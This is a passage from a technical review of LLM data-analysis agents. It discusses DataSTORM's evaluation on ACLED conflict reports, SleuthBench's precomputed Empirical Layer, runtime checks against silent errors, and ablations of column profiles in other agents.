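The comparison doesn't show what the statistics contribute, because AgentPoirot starts from column statistics too. DataSTORM also used 22 questions per dataset, compared with 15 in AgentPoirot's standard routine, and InsightBench doesn't penalize extra findings.

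Later papers leave it unclear how strong a score 69.3% is. *EvoOntology* (2026) reports an insight score of 55.8% for its own system with Claude Opus 4.8, but its table lists AgentPoirot at 60% with the much older GPT-4o. *CIPHER* (2026) gives the agent the benchmark's own exploratory questions, and its judge checks only whether each reference insight was found.

### Twenty topics on armed conflict

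For a test on a larger database, Liu, Jiang and colleagues chose 20 articles that experts at ACLED had published in late 2024. They turned each into a neutral prompt that didn't reveal its conclusions. Each system had to write a report using the ACLED data and the web, but couldn't access ACLED's site or anything published after the article.

The DataSTORM paper compares its system with OpenAI Deep Research, a commercial research agent, in two configurations. Deep Research could run Python on the raw data files in one configuration and sent questions to DataSTORM's executor in the other.

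GPT-5 scored the reports in two ways. The first used a list of criteria that a model had drawn from the expert article, such as how far armed groups had expanded their territory. GPT-5 gave each report 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 on each criterion, and the average of these scores is the share of criteria matched.

The second was RACE, a method from Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*. The judge writes criteria and weights for the topic, covering comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. It then scores both the system's report and a reference report, and combines the two weighted totals:

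RACE score = 100 × system's total / (system's total + reference total)

A score of 50 means the two reports are equally good. GPT-5 also judged what share of each report's claims came from the ACLED data.

| System | Criteria matched | RACE score | Claims from the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, asking DataSTORM's executor | 48.5% | 46.1 | 30.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research, with data files | 51.2% | 46.8 | 23.3% |
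| DataSTORM | 61.8% | 52.6 | 66.4% |

When both systems used the same executor, the share of criteria DataSTORM matched was 13.3 points higher, so its lead doesn't come from better SQL alone. But newer models may explain some of the gap. DataSTORM explored with GPT-5 and wrote with GPT-5.1, whereas OpenAI's service offered only versions based on o3 and o4-mini, and the researchers used the o3 version.

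The judge may also have favoured DataSTORM. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4 points on a medical benchmark, compared with a panel of judges. That figure may not apply to conflict reports, and since o3 is also an OpenAI model, the judge could have favoured both systems to some extent. A bias of that size would explain less than half of DataSTORM's 10.6-point lead over the stronger baseline.

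### What the journalists preferred

Ten people with experience in investigative reporting also compared DataSTORM with the data-file version of OpenAI Deep Research. Two of them assessed each topic, without knowing which system had written which report. They first read the expert article, then rated both reports from 1 to 5 on seven aspects of newsworthiness:

| Aspect | OpenAI Deep Research | DataSTORM |
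|---|---|---|
| Public impact | 3.58 | 3.60 |
| Public interest | 3.30 | 3.50 |
| Institutional significance | 3.45 | 3.58 |
| Conflict and stakes | 3.43 | 3.83 |
| Originality | 2.21 | 3.05 |
| Human consequences | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| Follow-up potential | 3.38 | 3.38 |

Only the difference in originality was statistically significant, with DataSTORM rated higher in 24 of 39 evaluations and lower in 4. The evaluators preferred DataSTORM's report overall in 57.5% of comparisons, which could easily be chance with 40 evaluations. They preferred it to the expert article in 47.5% of comparisons, and preferred OpenAI Deep Research's report to the expert article in 30%.

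The evaluators credited DataSTORM with clear and distinctive arguments but often criticised its readability. They judged finished articles, and an article can be original and well argued but leave out the largest anomaly in the database, so their judgments don't show whether a report missed something important in the data.

### Removing the statistics and the thesis

The ablation comes closer to the question of omissions. The researchers ran it on ten of the 20 topics, again with GPT-5 as the judge:

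| Version | Criteria matched | RACE overall | Comprehensiveness | Depth | Readability | Claims from the database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 62.3% | 51.0 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 67.8% |
| Without summary statistics | 56.9% | 50.1 | 50.1 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 70.9% |
| Without a thesis | 48.8% | 48.6 | 47.4 | 48.1 | 50.8 | 71.9% |

Without the summary statistics, the share of criteria matched fell by 5.4 points. The only list of criteria the paper gives in full, on peace policy in Colombia, has 20 entries. On a list of that length, a 5.4-point drop is roughly equivalent to missing one criterion that had been fully covered, or scoring one step lower on about four.

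Removing the statistics lowered the overall RACE score by only 0.9. Under the RACE formula, the full system's reports scored about 4% higher than the reference reports, while those without statistics scored about the same as the references. RACE scores are close together by design, so a small change can reflect a real difference in quality. But 0.9 is still minor compared with the spread among the four specialised research agents that Du and colleagues tested, which scored from about 40 to 49.

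Without the summary statistics, depth fell by 1.5 points, more than any other part of the score, as one would expect if the statistics led the planner to better follow-up questions. Readability rose slightly, although Liu, Jiang and colleagues describe a decline across the RACE dimensions. The share of claims from the database also rose, so the statistics didn't help by making the reports rely more on the database, though they may have changed which parts of it the planner examined.

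Removing the thesis hurt performance more. The share of criteria matched fell by 13.5 percentage points, or nearly three criteria on a list of 20, and comprehensiveness fell more than any other part of the RACE score. This suggests that the thesis does more than narrow the search, because otherwise removing it should have raised comprehensiveness.

This does not prove that a hypothesis widens a search, for two reasons. First, the planner received a research strategy with each thesis, covering what evidence to gather, what comparisons to make and which counter-arguments to address. Such a strategy might help even without a thesis. Second, the criteria came from expert articles, many of them built around an argument, so a report organised the same way may meet the criteria better than a broad survey of the data would.

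### What the ablation leaves open

The ablation doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from making up for truncation, because it removes the statistics from short tables as well as long ones. The planner can already see every row of a short table, but a maximum or a list of frequent values might still draw its attention to something. Separating the two effects would take four versions of the system, with complete or truncated tables and with or without statistics. If the statistics mainly replace what truncation removes, they should help much more when the tables are truncated.

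The evaluation also doesn't count anomalies. The model that wrote the criteria was instructed to describe general trends and leave out specific numbers and dates, so a report could get full marks for covering the spread of violence without mentioning the one month in which deaths multiplied. As with other fixed lists, a report would earn no credit for an anomaly that the expert had missed. Some criteria concern matters that a table of violent events doesn't record, such as public trust in negotiations.

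### Ten topics and one judge

All three versions wrote about the same ten topics, which strengthens the comparison because an easy or difficult topic affects them equally. Scores clearly depend on the topic. The full system's RACE score was 51.0 on these ten topics and 52.6 on all 20. If both figures come from the same reports, it scored 54.2 on the other ten, and that 3.2-point gap is more than three times the effect of removing the statistics.

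The published table gives only averages, so readers can't tell how consistently the statistics helped. If removing them lowered scores on all ten topics, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but it would be quite plausible if scores fell on seven topics and rose on three.

A standard paired t-test leads to the same conclusion. The 5.4-point fall would be significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of the ten differences were below about 7.5 points. For the 13.5-point fall without a thesis, the standard deviation could be as high as 18.9. The effect of the thesis is therefore much less likely to be due to chance than the 5.4-point fall.

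The test has to allow for the small sample. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks, some with only three or ten questions, and found that the usual large-sample formula gives error bars that are too narrow. The ten topics also provide less information than ten independent topics would, because two concern the same Colombian president's peace efforts.

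Running the system again could also change the scores. *DR Tulu* (2025) reports that deep-research systems can give substantially different results on the same questions, partly because a search engine returns different pages for the same query. DataSTORM searches the web too, so two runs of the same version could differ for reasons unrelated to the summary statistics.

The judge is another source of error. In Du and colleagues' own tests, RACE agreed with human experts about which of two reports was better 71% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68% of the time. That is a good result for such a subjective task, but the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the tests didn't include GPT-5. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), other models chose between reports of similar length and quality without being given the detailed scoring criteria. Seven general-purpose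 models picked the higher-rated report in 75–92% of pairs.

Repeating the grading with GPT-5 would remove only some of this error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with each other only 76% of the time, so a result that holds when one judge repeats the grading can still change under a different judge. Unlike the InsightBench comparison, the ablation had no second judge. Self-preference is less of a concern in the ablation than in the comparison with OpenAI Deep Research, because GPT-5 was judging output from the same models in all three versions.

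The ablation gives good evidence that the thesis and its research strategy improved the reports by these measures, and weaker evidence that the statistics did. It gives no evidence about how many anomalies the statistics helped the planner find.

### Whether revising the thesis limits confirmation bias

A planner that builds a case for a thesis may look mainly for support and overlook the rest. DataSTORM tries to prevent this by reconsidering the thesis as results arrive. It can sharpen the thesis by adding detail or conditions, pivot to a different claim, or confirm the thesis as it stands. Across the ACLED runs it did these things 40 times:

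- sharpened the thesis 34 times
- pivoted 3 times
- confirmed it once
- confirmed and sharpened it twice

Liu, Jiang and colleagues also had an LLM judge compare the evidence in the final reports with the first version of each thesis. Of 342 relevant items, 267 supported the thesis, 59 qualified it, 13 were mixed and 3 refuted it. The researchers conclude that the revision process helps to limit confirmation bias, citing the 75 items (21.9%) that did not simply support the thesis.

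This may be reasonable, because DataSTORM writes its first thesis only after exploring the data, so the thesis should fit much of what it finds later. If the thesis is broadly right, DataSTORM should respond to new evidence by adding conditions, and frequent pivots would suggest that the first thesis was poor. The 59 qualifications also show that DataSTORM includes some unfavourable evidence.

But the same numbers could also come from a system that rarely questions its main idea. Sharpening can preserve a thesis despite contrary evidence by turning each exception into a condition. At the courier company, an agent might start with "late parcels cause refunds", find the on-time refunds at York, and change its thesis to "late parcels cause refunds at most depots". The new thesis is more accurate, but the agent is still studying delays and is no closer to the staff account. It would have to pivot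 to get there, and DataSTORM pivoted in 3 of 40 revisions.

The evidence count also has a selection problem. It covers only items that reached the final report, and the model that planned each report had instructions to prove the thesis with evidence, so the report may have left out any contrary findings the planner came across. The planner's instructions also gave priority to questions that would build, test or refine the thesis, so the queries may have missed other contrary findings.

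The analysis has no comparison group, so the 21.9% figure is hard to interpret. A version of DataSTORM that kept its first thesis throughout might have included just as many qualifications. A better test would start the system with a thesis the researchers know to be false and record how often it pivots. The current results show that DataSTORM can revise its thesis, but not that doing so makes it less biased.

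### What DataSTORM still missed

Weak time-series reasoning caused about five (45%) of the eleven poorly matched InsightBench findings that the researchers attributed to DataSTORM rather than to the reference list.

Summary statistics ignore row order, so they are identical for a steady rise and for the same values in reverse. To see the trend, the planner needs the rows in date order, a plot, or a statistic that compares early values with late ones. Adding the averages for the first and last quarters of the period to the column summary would be a simple way to reveal a steady rise, though not a brief spike in the middle.

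The planner inherits biases from its underlying model that affect which topics it investigates and how it frames them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues suggest more diverse exploration strategies as future work.

DataSTORM also assumes the data is clean. If someone loads a month of incidents twice, the planner might build a thesis about a surge in violence instead of looking for duplicate rows.

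## Comparisons with and without precomputed evidence

DataSTORM graded whole reports in its ablation, so the results couldn't show whether the statistics helped the planner find any particular pattern. Jia and colleagues tested this more directly with SleuthBench, where they planted a pattern in every table. Each model answered the same questions twice, once with only a Python tool and once with precomputed results as well.

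### How SleuthBench plants a pattern

The tables are 1,000-row versions of six public datasets on subjects such as bike rentals, house prices and road traffic. Each has a target column, such as the number of bikes rented, that the other columns might help to explain.

A program builds each question in three steps. In the "inverted-U" pattern, for example, the target is highest at some middle value of another column and lower on either side, as bike rentals might be with temperature:

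1. *Planting.* The program picks a numeric column and a central value. It changes the target by an amount that peaks at that value and declines on both sides, and it keeps a record of the edit.
2. *Validation.* A separate program divides the rows into five equal groups by their value in that column. It accepts the table only if a single group has the highest average target, the central value falls in that group, and the averages clearly rise and then fall.
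3. *Reference answer.* The column name comes from the record of the edit. To locate the peak, a function fits two smooth curves to the edited table and averages their highest points.

The program measures the peak instead of reusing the planted value because the original data is still there and may have shifted the peak. A correct answer must name the column and put the peak within 5% of the reference. The pattern wasn't in the original dataset, so remembering that dataset isn't enough.

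The questions come from 17 templates. Eight concern data quality, such as finding a category label that means "unknown". Nine concern feature effects, meaning how one column or a pair of columns influences the target. Applying the templates to the six datasets produced 70 table-question pairs that passed validation. Each question has a technical version and a business version, which might, for example, ask about a "sweet spot" instead of an inverted U. Six models answered all 140 questions, for 840 responses in each condition.

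### Results with Python alone

With only Python, the models answered 83.8% of the data-quality questions and 41.9% of the feature-effect questions correctly.

These questions reveal much of the answer, which matters because the first figure looks high compared with the tests in which agents overlooked planted faults. In one question, the agent is told that a yes-or-no column marks records for review and has to identify that column. In one of the templates on conditional anomalies, the table includes a column that flags the altered rows and several decoy columns that flag the same number of rows, so the agent only has to pick the right column. In another template, the agent has to identify the altered rows themselves, which is much closer to finding an anomaly unaided, but the published results don't include a separate score for it.

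Feature-effect questions require more searching because the agent has to decide both which columns to examine and how to examine them. Jia and colleagues point out that ranking columns by their simple association with the target can give a different order from ranking them by how much they improve a prediction.

### What the Empirical Layer contains

The precomputed results, which the researchers call the Empirical Layer, come through a second tool that the agent can call whenever it likes. They include:

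- column statistics and distributions
- correlations
- missing-value patterns
- outlier reports
- descriptions of the dataset
- fitted effects from an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM)

An EBM is a program that learns to predict the target from the other columns in a way that people can inspect. It adds up separate contributions:

predicted target = baseline + a contribution from each column + contributions from a few pairs of columns

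Suppose the courier company trains a model to predict the size of a refund. The baseline is £50. For a parcel that was 24 hours late and weighed 20 kg, the lateness adds £8, the weight adds £30, and the combination adds £12, so the prediction is £100. This £12 reflects that a delay increases the refund more when the parcel is heavy.

The program learns the contributions one column at a time, according to *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021). For each column, it grows a shallow decision tree that splits the column's values into a few ranges and assigns a number to each, then adds those numbers to the column's curve. It fits the next column's tree to the error that remains, and it cycles through the columns many times. Because no tree may use more than one column, each column keeps its own curve. The program adds pair terms to these curves,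 and a person can view the pair terms as heatmaps, according to *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023).

If a table contains an inverted-U relationship, the curve for that column has a hump, and the agent can read off where it peaks. A correlation can be close to zero for the same relationship, because the rise on one side cancels the fall on the other.

An EBM can't show everything. A pattern that appears only across three columns has no term in the sum, so the program misses it.

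### Which models and questions gained most

With the Empirical Layer, accuracy on feature effects rose from 41.9% to 68.0%, or from 161 to 261 correct answers out of 384. Accuracy on data quality went from 83.8% to 84.0%, a net gain of one answer out of 456. These are the percentages of feature-effect questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Python alone | With the Empirical Layer | Gain in points |
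|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7 | 65.6 | 35.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.8 | 53.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51.6 | 82.8 | 31.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 45.3 | 75.0 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.4 | 53.1 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.9 | 78.1 | 6.3 |

All six models improved on the same questions, so the overall gain is unlikely to be luck. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model with Python alone, answered only four more of the 64 questions correctly when given precomputed results. Such results may therefore matter less as models get better at running their own analyses. But GPT-5.6 Terra scored 20 points below Sol with Python alone and above it when both had precomputed results, so these results could also make up for a weaker model.

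The results cover all 840 responses, including the 229 in which the agents didn't open the layer. Some of the gain for the GPT models may also come from finishing within the step and token limits. Runs that reached a limit counted as wrong, and reading a finished curve takes fewer steps than fitting one.

The layer helped more with questions in business language. On feature effects, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 65.1% for business questions and from 51.0% to 70.8% for technical ones. A technical question often names the analysis to run, such as an interaction effect. A business question asks for two columns that look ordinary separately but reveal an unusual pattern together, so the agent has to work out what to measure. Mahmud and Kandogan's agent often failed at this step. Jia and colleagues suggest that the layer helps because it leaves fewer analyses to choose from.

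### One search for a pair of columns

A case study from the traffic dataset shows how the layer changed one search. The researchers had planted an effect that depended on the month and the temperature together:

| | Temperature below its median | Temperature above its median |
|---|---|---|
| Month below its median | Less traffic | More traffic |
| Month above its median | More traffic | Less traffic |

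The effect of temperature mostly cancels out when averaged over all months, as does the effect of month when averaged over all temperatures. An agent that examines one column at a time will therefore see little of either effect.

GPT-5.6 Luna received the business version of the question. With only Python, it compared several measures of how strongly pairs of columns affect traffic, including mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It incorrectly chose the weather description and the month.

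That pair has 336 possible combinations (28 weather categories times 12 months) for 1,000 rows, or about three rows each. With so few rows in each group, chance differences look like information, and an uncorrected score favours columns with many categories. Jia and colleagues say this may explain the wrong choice.

With the layer, Luna read the dataset description, looked up which columns were associated with traffic, and compared six of the EBM's pair effects. It chose month and temperature, which had the strongest effect of any pair. The layer had already fitted the pairs in the same way, so Luna could compare their effects directly and no longer had to invent a measure. The researchers selected this single example, and it doesn't show how often the layer changed a search this way.

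### Questions that announce a pattern

Every feature-effect question indicates that there is an effect to find, and most indicate what kind. An agent that knows one column has a sweet spot can look for a hump in the EBM's curves. An agent exploring on its own would see the same curves without knowing whether to look for a hump, a threshold or a pair effect, or whether any of them mattered. The 26-point gain therefore measures how much the layer helps an agent answer a question, and it may not carry over to noticing something unprompted.

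Because every table contains a planted pattern, the benchmark also can't show whether browsing dozens of fitted effects leads agents to report flukes.

The layer also depends on a choice of target. SleuthBench designates one column in each table as the target, and the EBM explains only that column. Someone who gives an agent the courier's refunds table and asks what is interesting hasn't chosen a target. The program could fit a separate EBM for every column, but the agent would have many more curves to look through.

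### Simple statistics or fitted effects

The layer combines simple statistics with fitted effects, and Jia and colleagues tested them only together. Their result therefore can't be attributed to simple statistics alone, such as those in DataSTORM, which has no fitted effects.

The improvement seems to come mostly from the EBM. Agents with Python can already get the simple statistics from one short command. Most of the planted effects are relationships between columns, which single-column statistics can't show. Accuracy hardly changed on data quality, where missing-value and outlier reports should be most useful, although the models were already doing well there. To settle the question, researchers would have to run the same models with the simple statistics alone and with the fitted effects alone.

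The benchmark also suits an EBM unusually well. Its feature effects involve either one column or a pair, which are the two kinds of term in an EBM. One of the researchers, Rich Caruana, helped develop this type of model. The validator rejects patterns that are too weak or ambiguous to measure, so the planted effects are also fairly clear. The gain would probably be smaller for fainter patterns or ones that involve three columns.

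### Starting with evidence from the files

Another way to provide evidence in advance is to search the data for material that is relevant to the question. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, built a system that does this and then checks the agent's operations as it works. (They call it RADAR, but it has no connection with the benchmark of that name by Gu and colleagues.)

Before any question arrives, the system profiles every file, recording its columns, the kinds of values they hold, some sample content, and whether it inspected all or only part of the file. When a question comes in, a language model identifies the pieces of information needed to answer it and selects the files likely to contain them. The agent then starts with relevant rows and passages, their locations, and a report of what the search left out. It can also read the rest of each selected file.

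To measure what this adds, Yan and colleagues ran a version that started with only file metadata, such as names. In another version, they kept the initial evidence but turned off the checks. All three versions used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 1,054 tasks from three benchmarks. The first row of the table counts tasks, and the others give scores out of 100:

| | Full system | No initial evidence | No runtime checks |
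|---|---|---|---|
| Silent errors | 289 | 409 | 377 |
| KramaBench score | 72.3 | 61.6 | 64.6 |
| DA-Code score | 52.9 | 48.9 | 50.6 |
| DABStep score | 52.4 | 44.2 | 42.2 |

A silent error is a run that scored zero even though the agent delivered a normal-looking result and reported no problem. This excludes crashes, runs that produced nothing, and flawed answers that earned partial credit. Silent errors made up 27% of all tasks with the full system and 39% without the initial evidence. Scores also fell on all three benchmarks without that evidence, so the agent did worse, and fewer crashes alone can't explain the increase.

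The initial evidence mattered most on KramaBench, where the agent has to find the right files in a large collection. Removing this evidence took away both the description of the data and the help in choosing files, so the ablation doesn't show how much the description contributed by itself.

Silent errors are wrong answers to predefined questions. Most don't involve a missed anomaly, but the same mistake can cause both. In one run, a competing agent's join raised no error but dropped a whole year of data. An agent looking for an unusual year could miss it this way.

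### Checks while the agent works

When the researchers removed only the runtime checks, silent errors rose from 289 to 377. The checks had their largest effect on DABStep, whose tasks involve many steps.

The checks compare each operation with what the system has already recorded about the data. Suppose an agent filters a table for "United States", but a complete list of the column's values contains only "USA" and "Canada". The system rejects the query and returns the list. If the system has only a preview of the column, it lets the query run, because "United States" might be among the values missing from the preview. An agent can't tell these two cases apart when its harness truncates a table without marking the cut.

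Another check applies when an agent combines two tables without specifying how the rows match. A competing agent merged two top-five rankings this way and got 25 rows instead of five. Yan and colleagues' system blocked the same operation, and its agent then paired the entries by rank. If a join or filter returns no rows, the system inspects the columns involved and sends the agent a diagnosis. This diagnosis would probably have caught AgentPoirot's failed join.

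All these checks work by inspecting an operation, so they can catch an error in a breakdown of refunds by staff account but can't detect that the breakdown was never done.

### Removing profiles from other agents

Several other groups have removed automatic profiles from agents that answer set questions about databases or files. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) runs a fixed set of queries on each database before receiving any questions. The profile gives the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of each numeric column, the most frequent values of each category column, and the share of missing values. It also identifies columns with misleading types, such as dates stored as whole numbers.

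Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MCI-SQL*, tested different kinds of information about columns separately. Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *DS-STAR*, have a model write a short program for each file that prints a description of its contents. These are the results of removing the profiles or parts of them:

| System | What the researchers removed | Correct with it | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
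| ProSPy | The whole column profile | 54.5% | 48.1% |
| MCI-SQL | Value ranges and formats | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| DS-STAR, easy questions | File descriptions | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| DS-STAR, hard questions | File descriptions | 45.2% | 27.0% |

The ProSPy comparison used 110 questions, so the difference is only seven answers. When a table is very large, Yang and colleagues compute their statistics from a sample. A sample is usually enough to show an agent what a column contains, but it can easily miss a single odd month.

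The larger effect in DS-STAR probably has a different cause. Its questions draw on seven files in several formats, including written documents, and without descriptions of what each file contains, the agent doesn't know where to look. *AgenticData* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which removing a profiling agent reduced overall accuracy to 5%. The column names were often unclear and the existing descriptions inadequate, so the profile served as the missing data dictionary. These results show that agents need to know what their columns mean, but they provide little evidence on whether a maximum or a median leads an agent to an anomaly.

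The MCI-SQL results suggest that more statistics aren't always better. Adding each column's number of missing values lowered accuracy from 67.5% to 65.0%, and adding the number of rows lowered it to 66.0%. These drops are small and could be due to chance, and the model, GPT-4o, is now old. A count of missing values could also expose a data fault, even if it is useless for writing a query that someone has already specified.

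*ProfiliTable* (2026) compares two kinds of profile rather than removing profiles altogether. Its usual profiler explores the data based on the task. Replacing it with fixed rules that collect basic information about each column lowered every score, most of all on multi-step tasks. A task-led profile may be better for completing the task, but it could also miss the same things the agent misses. If the task is to explain delays, a task-led profiler is unlikely to examine staff accounts, whereas a fixed routine would include them.

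### Small effects and unused evidence

Some comparisons found little or no benefit from extra information. Łabędzki and colleagues' agents did no better in the supply-chain simulation with ready-made summary tables. In the Data Agent Benchmark, Ma and colleagues found that agents made three to nine more tool calls per run without database descriptions or hints, which may be why their scores fell so little. An agent that can query the data freely can often find the information a profile would have provided, as long as it can identify what it needs.

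A small overall effect can also hide two large ones. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?*, Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with a tool that translates business terms into SQL. That SQL was also the agent's only source for the real table and column names. In one set of tests, removing the tool lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance.

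The researchers then replaced the tool with a lookup that showed the names but did no translating. Comparing the three versions, they found that seeing the names raised accuracy by 24.9 points, while using the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. DataSTORM's 5.4-point drop without its statistics could likewise be the net effect of some figures helping and others distracting the planner.

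Useful evidence doesn't help an agent that ignores it. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) put deliberately misleading results from a data analysis into the prompts of GPT-5 mini agents that build prediction programs. The agents tended to ignore the analysis. That can be the right decision when an analysis is false, so this doesn't prove that they would have ignored a correct one. But Au and colleagues also observed that the agents ran their own analyses and then didn't use them to decide what to do next.
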